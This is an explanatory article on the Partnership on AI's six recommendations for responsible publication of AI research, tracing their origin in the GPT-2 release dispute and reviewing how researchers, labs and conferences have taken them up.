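# The Partnership on AI's six recommendations for responsible publication of AI research

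## How the recommendations came about and who wrote them

On 6 May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organization whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, published a white paper about AI research that other people might misuse. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, for the people who lead research teams, and for conferences and journals. Biologists and computer security researchers already had procedures for publishing dangerous findings. AI researchers mostly did not, and the Partnership offered the white paper as a first step towards some. In one line each, the recommendations are:

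1. Researchers should disclose more in their papers, including likely consequences and the computing power used.
2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project.
4. Research leaders should commend researchers who identify negative consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how well authors engage with consequences.
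6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process to evaluate papers for risk.

The consequences in question are *downstream consequences*: the eventual effects of research on society, usually once someone has applied it.

Technology companies had announced the Partnership in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that it would research and recommend best practices and did not intend to lobby governments. Its initial funding came from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page. Several of these companies run laboratories covered by the white paper's advice, so safeguards against company influence matter. By the Partnership's own account, its bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and the directors have no say over the substance of individual projects. Researchers seem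 to have found the Partnership fairly credible. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey that asked 524 machine learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. The Partnership averaged 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 3, between the United Nations (1.74) and the European Union (1.98).

### The dispute over GPT-2

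The white paper grew out of a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that the AI laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code because people might use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and hoped it would prompt the field to discuss publication norms.

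OpenAI adopted *staged release*, the practice for which GPT-2 became known, in May, though it had not been the plan in February. It means releasing weaker versions of a system first and watching what happens before releasing more. The small version of GPT-2 released in February had 117 million parameters, the values that a model learns in training. OpenAI followed it with versions of 345 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

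According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model as a bid for media attention and a blow to academic openness, while people in AI policy were largely pleased. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the most detailed complaint. It objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, and had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. The EFF worried more that if one respected laboratory withheld its work and called this responsible, others could do the same. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, it argued, and they publish partly because the field has a culture of openness.

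EFF also criticized OpenAI for describing the decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the phrase comes from, responsible disclosure (also called *coordinated disclosure*) means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. With convincing fake text, there is no vendor to tell and no patch to wait for. The critics were right about this, and the Partnership on AI later listed the same difficulty on its project page. For example, a researcher who finds a new way to make realistic fake video has no obvious person to notify, because the weakness lies in human eyesight.

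OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that attention to misuse was the only sustainable path for AI research. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and two other teams had explicitly taken a similar staged approach to release. An independent researcher who had promised to publish a copy of the model in defiance of OpenAI changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others.

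When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is little evidence that the delay worked, because one would expect the same result if the model had been harmless all along. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested that much of the disagreement between the two sides came down to a few factual beliefs. People differed over the size of the risks, including those of restriction, which can concentrate power in a few wealthy laboratories. They also differed over whether holding work back buys time for defenses or merely lets someone else publish first, and over how soon far more dangerous systems would arrive. If such systems would arrive soon, the field had reason to practice restraint early, on a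 model that did not need it. This last belief explains why, in the CSET account, policy people welcomed the decision even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

### From a dinner to a workshop

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the announcement, the Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner on the subject. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described an exercise from the dinner in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* Guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an advance with possible malicious uses. The material under review was a paper, code, training data and a trained model. Depending on the group, the advance was a breakthrough in video synthesis, automated detection of software vulnerabilities, or conversation and reading comprehension.

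The players kept returning to timing. Other laboratories were probably close behind, so refusing to publish might only delay similar work by months or years. The more useful question was whether a delay would leave time to build defenses, and whether a small number of organizations could put them in place. Many guests also thought it was easier to change a project at the design stage than to finish it and then withhold it, an idea that reappeared two years later as the third recommendation.

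Afterwards, a short survey of 20 AI researchers found no consensus on review. Some thought openness remained the best norm in almost all cases, others thought review before publication might be useful, and the rest favored sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the community restricted openness at all, it should standardize the rules rather than leave each organization to invent its own.

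Twenty people at a dinner are weak evidence, and Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific. The much larger survey by Zhang and colleagues that autumn is better evidence. In that survey, 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review for work with some chance of adverse impact. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model, which is what OpenAI had withheld. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, so the figures are not exact. Still, they suggest that the field was less attached to releasing everything than the angry reaction to GPT-2 made it seem.

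The Partnership's work grew out of a wish for common rules. OpenAI began a research collaboration with it on publication norms in mid-2019, and the project page lists ways uncoordinated caution can backfire. For example, a laboratory might delay a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor might launch a similar system without any in the meantime. A team that withholds its training data might have its paper rejected by a conference that requires public data.

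The Partnership also put a feedback form online, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*. Visitors could rate 13 possible approaches on a scale from "actively harmful" to actively useful. One was a paper on best practices. Others included an interactive risk assessment tool, a steering committee of experts, an online platform for peer review of risks, and advocacy for regulation of AI research publication. The white paper has no tally of the answers, so it is unclear how much they influenced the choice of approach.

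The Partnership then hosted two public meetups with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, another non-profit, on 13 and 20 May 2020. The institute afterwards submitted six proposals of its own. Meanwhile, Partnership staff studied how other fields had handled dangerous knowledge, such as the H5N1 bird flu papers and the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws.

The last large event was a workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. That year, NeurIPS had begun to require a *broader impact statement*, a passage on a paper's possible good and bad effects on society. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, the workshop's organizers, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020), described two reactions to the new rule. Some people saw it as a crucial first step towards protecting those at risk of harm. Others doubted that AI researchers were the right people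 to reason about social effects, which may take different expertise and the involvement of those affected.

In a write-up under the same title, Campbell (2021) counted 15 accepted papers and listed panels on peer review, harms from research and the publication of language models. The guest list overlaps heavily with the white paper's acknowledgments. Three panelists and a researcher who wrote one of the accepted papers became named contributors, and all four of Campbell's co-organizers gave feedback. This made the advice well informed. It probably also means that researchers who thought the subject was not their concern had less influence on the text, though the Partnership acknowledged meeting them.

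### What became of the Montreal proposals

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's proposals (2020) are the only full set of outside suggestions that readers can compare with the final six recommendations.

| Montreal proposal | Outcome in the white paper |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks or outside expert panels to guide publication decisions | Became further work, as advisory bodies and risk levels |
| Longer page limits, to make room for negative results | Extra length survives, but for discussing consequences; negative results disappear |
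| A network of peers to assess risks and benefits | Became further work, as a database of experts; recommendation 6 also calls for varied expertise |
| Broad impact statements at all venues | Survives in recommendations 1 and 5, in a looser format |
| Publication of expected results before a project starts | Disappears; the early review in recommendation 3 comes closest |
| Peer review that asks about risk and demands more of risky papers | Survives in recommendations 5 and 6, without a scoring scheme |

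Under the scoring scheme, each reviewer would have rated the likelihood of each listed risk from 0 to 5, multiplied each rating by a weight for how dangerous the risk is, and added up the products. The venue would have averaged the reviewers' totals. If the average was above a set threshold, it would have rejected the paper, sent it to outside experts or published it under stricter conditions. Someone would have had to choose the weights, but the Partnership saw no consensus in the field on what counts as risky research. It left risk levels for later and tied the amount of discussion expected of authors to the size of a paper's contribution.

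The Partnership did not explain why the proposals on negative results and advance statements of what a study should find are missing from the final six recommendations. A likely reason is that both are mainly remedies for unreliable science, which the Partnership treated as a separate subject. Pre-registration, the nearest established practice, appears only in an appendix, as an example of sound method. This does not fully explain the omission, because the institute also wanted researchers to publish the social and ethical effects they expected. Such a record would have let others check years later how good the predictions were, and none of the six recommendations provides for that.

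Some of the ideas that survived came from outside the Montreal institute. NeurIPS already required impact statements when the institute recommended them, and the Partnership credited recommendation 5 to a 2018 proposal from computing researchers.

### Authorship

Catalogs and web pages credit the white paper to different authors. The Partnership on AI's announcement of *Managing the Risks of AI Research* has the byline "PAI Staff", while Lancaster University's repository lists the paper as Lindley and Campbell (2021), with Joseph Lindley first.

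According to the white paper's acknowledgments, Rosie Campbell, a Partnership on AI staff member, led the project and the writing, Madhulika Srikumar provided feedback, and Hudson Hongo was the editor. Nine people from outside the Partnership made "significant contributions": Grace Abuhamad, Emily Jarratt, Bran Knowles, Joseph Lindley, Aviv Ovadya, Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, Sara R. Jordan, Liesbeth Venema and Ben Zevenbergen. Nothing in the document supports listing Lindley, who worked at Lancaster, as first author. The paper is best cited to the Partnership as an institution, with Campbell as lead writer.

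Another 20 people gave feedback, including employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The Partnership said the text should not be read as the view of any particular member organization or of the contributors' employers, so the feedback did not commit these companies to following the advice.

### Terms and scope

Much of the confusion in the consultations arose because people used "responsible research" to mean different things, which an appendix separates. *Research integrity* is honest and transparent reporting that makes findings robust and repeatable. *Research ethics* covers how researchers conduct a study, for instance whether they protect participants and handle data responsibly. *Downstream consequences* come after the study. With a face recognition system, whether the reported accuracy holds up is a matter of integrity, and whether the people in the training photographs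 consented is a matter of ethics. If a police force later uses the system to track a minority, that is a downstream consequence, and it can happen even if the study had no problems with integrity or ethics.

The white paper concentrates on publication, which it defines as any release of research, including preprints, blog posts and code. It covers company laboratories as well as universities, but largely leaves out funding decisions and product deployment. The Partnership admitted that there is often no clear line between publishing AI research and launching a product, and it listed rules for deployment as further work. This is a real limitation, because the model that started the dispute was a piece of software and the argument was over who should get to run it. The paper addresses the three groups closest to research and peer review, which were also the best represented among the Partnership's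 contacts. It left guidance for grantmakers and policymakers to a later edition.

### Why researchers should share responsibility

All six recommendations are based on the view that researchers are partly responsible for the effects of their work. Some people in the consultations disagreed, seeing their task as scientific progress alone. In its first appendix, the Partnership replies that researchers are members of society and still have obligations to it at work, especially where they know more than anyone else. It adds that funders pay for AI research because they expect it to have scientific or commercial effects, so its effects are part of the enterprise from the start. Those effects can be harmful, because accidents happen and some people are malicious. The Partnership also points out that biosecurity researchers already accept a similar duty, and that scientists in general accept duties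 of integrity and ethics.

One objection is that researchers who understand how a model works may still not know what a government or a fraudster will do with it. The Partnership's own project page noted that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment. The appendix responds by dividing the work. Researchers know the limits and likely applications of their work and can act early, but people from other disciplines are needed to assess indirect effects, and regulators, companies and publishers also have to help with mitigation.

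That reply is reasonable, but it supports a fairly modest duty to think about consequences and tell others about them. It does not show when anyone should withhold a result, and the Partnership did not claim that it does. The Partnership held that the responsible course for most research is to publish as widely as possible, and it reserved redaction and staged release for rare cases. The appeal to biosecurity is the weakest step. It shows that a research community can accept such a norm, but not that the norm prevents harm, and elsewhere in the white paper the Partnership called the efficacy of the US biosecurity advisory board unclear.

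### Three kinds of uptake

*Uptake* means that someone has adopted a practice the white paper recommends. It is little evidence of the paper's influence unless we know how the practice arose.

Laboratories and conferences sometimes cite the white paper when they introduce a policy. These citations are the most direct evidence available of its influence, though people also cite documents to support decisions they have already made. More often, a policy only resembles the white paper's advice. The resemblance may come from the white paper, but it may equally come from NeurIPS, public criticism of a particular paper, or the same people sitting on several committees.

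Other practices began before May 2021, including OpenAI's staged release, the NeurIPS impact statement and the NeurIPS paper checklist, which the conference announced six weeks before the white paper appeared. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before sharing it, as Whittlestone and Ovadya noted. The Partnership described the OpenAI and NeurIPS efforts as pilots and built on them, so those efforts influenced the white paper rather than the other way around.

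## What individual researchers are asked to do

The first two recommendations are for researchers, because they know their work best. Before 2021, critics had attacked several AI researchers for overlooking harm, for example in papers that claimed to predict sexual orientation or "trustworthiness" from photographs of faces. The Partnership on AI argued that researchers who think about consequences in advance are less likely to be caught off guard, and that describing their work clearly protects it from misrepresentation.

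### What a paper should report

Recommendation 1 asks authors to report three things, even if no conference or journal requires them or the work appears without peer review.

*Contribution and motivation* means how large an advance the paper makes and what it is for. Readers often cannot tell whether a paper offers a slightly better score on a familiar test or a new technique. Motivation matters most when the risks are obvious. Someone who publishes a way to manipulate video should name legitimate uses, such as film effects, and any existing countermeasures, such as software that detects altered images, so that readers have something to weigh against the risks. The Partnership did not insist that all research have a socially useful application.

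The Partnership asks researchers to discuss *downstream consequences* in every paper. It expected many to feel unqualified to predict them, especially the indirect ones, and said that nobody needs to produce a complete list. The purpose is to give researchers regular practice, which should make them better at prediction. This is plausible, but none of the studies described below checked whether authors' predictions came true.

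*Computing resources* means the amount of computation the project used. Other researchers need this figure to repeat the work and can use it to help estimate the environmental impact. It also indicates the resources a malicious person would need to train a similar system.

### Making discussion normal

Recommendation 2 is that researchers discuss the consequences of their work throughout a project, not only when they write it up. They could hold a seminar on possible effects, ask colleagues and supervisors what applications they foresee, collaborate with people in other disciplines, or try design fiction, which means inventing future products and stories to explore what a technology might do.

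The Partnership on AI also put a list of prompt questions on its project page. They include, in shortened form:

- Suppose that in a year you regret having published. What went wrong? What if you regret *not* having published?
- Two weeks after publication, your research assistant walks up to your desk looking horrified. What happened?
- Who might want to misuse the work, and do they have the computing power, money, data and skill?
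- If you do not publish, how soon will another group make the same discovery?

The two questions about regret are useful because they make researchers consider the downsides of holding back as well as those of publishing. The last two questions are less vivid, but researchers can look for evidence to answer them.

### How much reflection a paper needs

The Partnership on AI recommended that, when discussing risks, authors concentrate on what people can do with the new work that they could not do before. For risks shared with similar research, authors can cite an earlier paper that discusses them thoroughly. Every paper that makes face recognition more accurate, for example, carries some risk of helping surveillance, and if all their authors wrote about this at length, readers would get the same paragraph hundreds of times. The amount of original reflection should be proportional to the paper's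 contribution, so a short statement with a citation may be enough for an incremental advance, while a major one calls for a substantial discussion.

In this invented example, a team develops a method for putting one person's face onto another person in a video. Existing methods can already do this with ten minutes of footage of the person whose face is used. The table shows what the team might report if its method were a small improvement and if it were a breakthrough.

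| | Small improvement | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Less flicker around the jaw; still needs ten minutes of footage | Needs one photograph and works live on a video call |
| Motivation | Film effects | Film effects, and letting witnesses speak on video without showing their faces |
| Consequences | Cites an earlier paper on fake pornography and fraud; adds that detectors which look for jaw flicker may now miss more fakes | Discusses people with almost no footage online, who are now easy targets; discusses live impersonation; reports how well existing detectors work |
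| Computing | 8 processors for 100 hours | 8 processors for 100 hours |

The computing figure gives a rough idea of what a misuser would have to spend. Training on eight processors for 100 hours uses 800 processor-hours. At an invented rental price of $2 per processor-hour, repeating the training would cost $1,600, which many fraudsters could afford.

Authors need to be clear about what the figure covers. If the team trained its system 20 times before it worked, the whole project used 16,000 processor-hours, or $32,000. That total is the right number for the environmental impact, but a misuser who has read the paper only needs the final run. If the team also releases the trained model, a misuser can skip the training and adapt the model to a victim, which would take half an hour on one processor and cost $1. This calculation leaves out data and skill, so it gives only part of the real cost.

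The Partnership raised an objection to the proportionality rule in a footnote. A small advance in a technology with known harms could push that technology past a tipping point and into wide use. Suppose the team's small improvement also cut training from 800 processor-hours to 8. This might be a minor piece of engineering, but it would lower the price of misuse from $1,600 to $16.

The Partnership replied that a separate risk review handles such cases better, because reviewers can consider delaying or withholding a paper, whereas authors would mostly repeat well-known harms. It added that if a contribution makes a technology vastly more scalable, the authors should reflect on that in particular.

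That addition covers the $16 case. It also suggests that when a paper's scientific importance and its added capability differ, the added capability should decide how much the authors write. The rest of the reply is weaker. Many conferences had no such review, and preprints and blog posts do not go through one. A tipping point can also come from several papers together. If ten papers in a row each cut the cost by a third, it falls from $1,600 to about $28. Each paper is incremental and can properly cite the one before, so the rule doesn't require anyone to discuss the total reduction.

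### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS had already tried something close to recommendation 1 in 2020, when it required broader impact statements. The statements did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them. It was unclear whether a statement could affect a paper's acceptance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that one official page said the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers said it might reject papers on ethical grounds.

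Most authors made some attempt at a statement. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted anything over 60 words as an attempt, read the 361 shorter statements, and concluded that 185 papers (10%) had in effect opted out. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, but only 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The median statement had 138 words. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, had 4,337 words.

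A short statement can be appropriate, since the proportionality rule calls for one when a paper is incremental. The GPT-3 paper, fittingly, had the longest. But Ashurst and colleagues did not measure how much each paper contributed, so we cannot tell from their data whether authors generally wrote more about bigger advances.

The statements leaned slightly positive. On average, each used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure, since authors can describe a benefit without using any such word.

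Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and sorted passages into themes. Efficiency was the most common type of impact, appearing in 30% of statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on the environment appeared in 10% and effects on work in 6%. Authors often treated efficiency as good in itself, without explaining how it would benefit anyone. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, but only 10% mentioned when the impacts might occur.

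The quality of the statements varied a lot. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 of the papers that were online before the conference. Some authors used the statement as a sales pitch or set harms against unrelated benefits. Others put all responsibility on later engineers and users. One paper said that a failure of its method in extreme circumstances would confuse researchers or engineers but have no negative consequences for society. Better statements admitted uncertainty, considered several groups of people or gave concrete examples of failure. Boyarskaya and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurred, and papers that appear early may not be typical.

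A survey helps explain why the statements were thin. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, 74% of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The vast majority of these submitters spent less than two hours on the statement. More than 75% believed it had no influence on whether their paper was accepted, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess it. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. About 84% had written the statement with their co-authors and no outside help, so the conversations that recommendation 2 calls for were probably uncommon. 92% said examples would have helped. The sample is small and self-selected, and Abuhamad later contributed to the white paper, but the answers fit what the other studies found in the statements.

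Some researchers resisted for reasons beyond a lack of examples. *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), from the Partnership on AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CIFAR, summarizes a talk by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2021. Raji described researchers' habit of throwing their work "over the wall" to engineers and treating its uses as the engineers' responsibility. Better guidance would not change the minds of researchers who think this way.

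The timing also limited the experiment. NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced, and Nanayakkara and colleagues thought most authors wrote their statements near the end of their projects. By then it was too late to change the research. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist the following year, so nobody could see whether authors would have improved with practice.

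### What authors have written since

Later studies mostly cover natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,580 ethics statements from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Most were disclaimers, such as a statement that the authors followed a code of ethics, and over a third identified no ethical issue. The researchers also surveyed 200 people, some of them professionals in the field. Members of the public raised concerns that the papers had not mentioned, including isolation, over-dependence and the loss of human creativity. This supports the Partnership's advice to talk to people outside the field.

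The largest recent study is less encouraging. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analyzed the forms that accompanied 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major language processing conference. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the question asking whether they had discussed any potential risks of their work. Among those who answered "no", 17.1% left the explanation blank.

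Jinnath and Zhao regard the 53% as a failure of responsible practice. This is somewhat harsh, because an author who answers "no" has said only that the paper does not discuss risks, and some incremental papers have little to add. Under the proportionality rule, though, those authors should still cite a fuller discussion elsewhere rather than leave the box empty. The figure also does not show that practice has worsened since NeurIPS 2020, where 10% opted out, because the field and the question were both different.

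Authors did much better on the questions about experiments, one of which covers model size and computing budget. Reporting computing use is probably the easiest part of recommendation 1 to adopt, because authors already have the number and do not have to speculate. Little of this is due to the white paper, since the EMNLP form descends from earlier checklists on reproducibility and data use, and from the NeurIPS checklist.

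A few authors do roughly what the Partnership had in mind. In its checklist, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes its own impact as negligible but says that the wider field has clear potential negative impacts, which it discusses in the appendices. This separates the capability the paper adds from the risks it shares with the field. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) says only that its benchmark analysis has no obvious or direct link to potential harms. That may well be true, but the paper explains little of the reasoning behind it.

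### Would authors understate their contribution?

The Partnership on AI admitted that its rule gives authors a reason to play down their work. The rule asks for more writing about risks when a contribution is bigger, so authors can save effort by presenting theirs as modest.

Some NeurIPS statements from 2020 fit this worry. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one paper whose authors said their method improved existing capabilities rather than creating a radically new one, and concluded that it was unlikely to facilitate misuse. But the authors may have been right. They wrote this before the white paper proposed its rule, so the rule cannot have caused it.

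Authors seem unlikely to play down a whole paper, because reviewers judge papers partly on novelty and significance, and doing so would risk rejection just to save a few paragraphs. They are more likely to describe a method as a leap forward in the introduction and as a modest refinement in the passage on risks. Reviewers can catch this by comparing the two passages. Researchers could also measure how common it is by making the same comparison across many papers, which none of the four studies of the 2020 statements did.

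### Would a list of misuses help misusers?

The other side effect is that discussing possible misuse might provide a "roadmap" for people who want to do harm. How serious this is depends on whether such people lack ideas or resources, a question the Partnership raises on its project page. Fraudsters already know they can impersonate someone with a fake video, so a paper that mentions this gives little away, but one that describes an attack nobody has thought of could do more harm.

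Most of the published statements were probably too general to help anyone. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a typical warning that malicious actors could use a technology for fake news, impersonation and deceit. Even in research on the security of language systems, where one would expect more detail, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that most of the papers it surveyed did not mention potential misuse.

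But the white paper asks authors to be more specific than this, and specific warnings carry more risk. In the face-swapping example, the warning "this could be used for fraud" is harmless but nearly useless. Naming the detector that the new method defeats would help its maintainers, but it would also help a fraudster choose a target.

The Partnership on AI suggested that authors could give reviewers the full discussion and redact parts of it before publication. This is sensible for the rare paper with a new and dangerous idea. It would be a poor general policy, because people building defenses would lose the information too, and other authors could not read or cite the redacted parts. It also doesn't help with preprints or blog posts, which have no reviewers.

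## What research leaders are asked to do, and what laboratories do

Even researchers who post preprints usually have a manager or supervisor. The third and fourth recommendations are for these managers and supervisors, who can change a project long before there is a paper. The Partnership on AI pointed to several releases that had embarrassed the institutions behind them. Microsoft suspended its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after launch, because it had picked up abusive language from users. MIT took down an image dataset that contained derogatory slurs and apologized. The Partnership claimed only that more thought in advance might have prevented some of these incidents.

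### Reviewing a project from the start

Recommendation 3 asks leaders to make room for discussing consequences at several points in a project, beginning when the team is still choosing what to work on. This can mean regular conversations or a standard approval process. Work with high-stakes applications, or work likely to be a large advance, needs a more thorough review. The suggested steps are roughly these:

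- Ask researchers about possible consequences while their ideas are at an early stage.
- Hold seminars where researchers present their work to colleagues. Some of the audience can try to think of harms while others look for ways to prevent them.
- Bring in people from other fields, if possible by hiring a social scientist, and ask communities that the work might affect.
- If a worrying risk turns up, try to change the direction of the project. Hard cases may need an ethicist.
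- Tell the public how the review works and what the team has learned from it.

The main argument for starting early is that a project gets harder to change as it progresses. If the face-swapping team from the earlier example thinks about misuse in its first month, it can build a detector alongside the method or choose a method that leaves a visible trace. If it waits until the tool is finished, it may have to choose between releasing something dangerous and shelving a year's work. The Partnership on AI's project page describes a team with even fewer options. Halfway through its project, the team realizes that parts of its work are risky to publish, but its funder requires it to publish everything.

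The drawback of reviewing a project early is that people know least about it then. Reviewers may worry about a tool that never works and miss the one that does, which is why the recommendation calls for discussion at several points. Researchers may also avoid slow reviews, so the project page suggests letting low-risk work through quickly.

### Why ethics boards for human research do not fill the role

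Many universities already have a committee that approves research in advance. In the United States, this is the *institutional review board* (IRB), which protects the welfare of human participants. An appendix to the white paper explains why the Partnership on AI did not give the job to IRBs.

If a company pays for the face-swapping project, US rules may not require IRB approval. If a university team trains the system on existing videos, the project may fall under an exemption for second-hand data. If a board does review the project, it will consider risks to people in the study, not to someone whom a fraudster impersonates two years later. IRBs also differ between countries and take a lot of money and staff to run.

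The Partnership's informal alternative takes fewer resources, is more flexible, and gives teams practice before anyone designs stricter rules. But it shares one of the formal approach's gaps, because nobody can make a private laboratory hold a seminar.

*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which requires AI researchers seeking funding to identify any risks their research poses to society and explain how the design of the research will reduce them. This is close to recommendation 3, since the review concerns risks to society and takes place while the design can still change. The funding gives researchers a reason to take part. Srikumar and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the white paper, do not credit it with Stanford's scheme, so the two can only be called similar.

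### Commending people who find problems

When researchers point out a harm in their own work or a colleague's, a funder or client may back out. A conference may reject the paper on ethical grounds, or delay it so long that another team publishes first. The public may turn against the laboratory. Recommendation 4 asks leaders to support and commend people who raise problems anyway. The Partnership on AI hoped that this would reveal risks while they were still easy to fix, and that laboratories that were frank about downsides would earn more trust.

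Managers can praise researchers who delay a paper and protect them from resentful colleagues, but they cannot stop a rival from publishing first. On its project page, the Partnership on AI suggests that these researchers publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string computed from the file. The hash does not reveal the text, but once the paper is out, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the authors had the result earlier. Alternatively, a journal could accept the paper and hold it until an agreed date, and the authors could show employers a log of their delayed papers. These measures would probably help an ambitious young researcher more than praise would, though they need cooperation from journals and employers.

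Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about risks, which the white paper does not discuss. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A manager who praises a written warning also confirms that the company received it.

### How laboratories review their papers

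Some companies reviewed research before the white paper, but the Partnership on AI noted that they rarely published the details. Outsiders often could not tell whether a review considered effects on society, or at what stage it happened. Google had already described its process in general terms, and Microsoft had already published Harms Modeling, a guide to working out whom a technology might hurt. The white paper lists the Microsoft guide as a resource.

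In 2022, Srikumar and colleagues welcomed newer efforts by research teams at companies such as DeepMind, Meta AI and OpenAI to set up ethics reviews, study societal impacts and share lessons. They still listed the lack of transparency in corporate review as a concern. One co-author worked at Meta AI, and another, Rosie Campbell, had led the writing of the white paper and had since moved to OpenAI. People who knew the recommendations well were therefore working inside the laboratories, but this does not show that the laboratories adopted them.

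Since then, the news has mostly been about companies making publication harder for competitive reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals to publish and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. Fortune (2026) described the embargoed work as strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

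Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' accounts that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If those accounts are right, some researchers who found problems lost a publication because of it, which bears directly on recommendation 4.

In 2025, Meta added a further review for its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR). Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that the change annoyed members of the group. Some saw it as a limit on their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, considered stepping down, partly because of the change and partly because a colleague was appointed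 chief scientist of another Meta lab. AI companies more broadly now withhold research that they might once have shared, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

Recommendation 3 calls for reviewing research for harm to society long before a paper is finished. Checking whether a finished paper would help a competitor does not implement this recommendation, even in part, although it also adds an approval step before publication.

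Strict rules may also drive researchers away. The Partnership's project page described a hypothetical talented young researcher who chooses an employer with no internal review to publish freely. Fortune reported in August 2026 that DeepMind's balance of hires and departures had worsened around the time its publication rules tightened. Researchers at Zeki, whose data the article used, thought the rules might have made the lab less attractive. This is weak evidence, since 21% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Meta, where publishing had also become harder.

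### Ways to release less than everything

Laboratories that find a risk have more choices than publishing or not publishing. The Partnership on AI's project page sets out a range of release options, which researchers can combine.

| What to limit | Options |
|---|---|
| Timing | Wait until safeguards are ready; release weaker versions first; wait for a trigger, such as another group being about to publish; announce a release date, or a date for reconsidering |
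| Recipients | Share with trusted collaborators or relevant experts; let people apply for access |
| Content | Report the finding without key details; release a small test dataset, a weaker model or only some of the code; offer an online interface instead of the model itself |
| Terms of use | Forbid certain uses, or forbid passing the work on |

The Partnership did not expect any of these to prevent misuse forever. They make misuse harder and allow time to develop defenses. They also have drawbacks: other scientists cannot fully check work they cannot reproduce, vetting applicants takes effort, and a license will not deter a criminal. A laboratory can also misjudge which part of a system is dangerous. In one of the project page's scenarios, a student reconstructs a whole system from the parts its makers thought were safe to publish.

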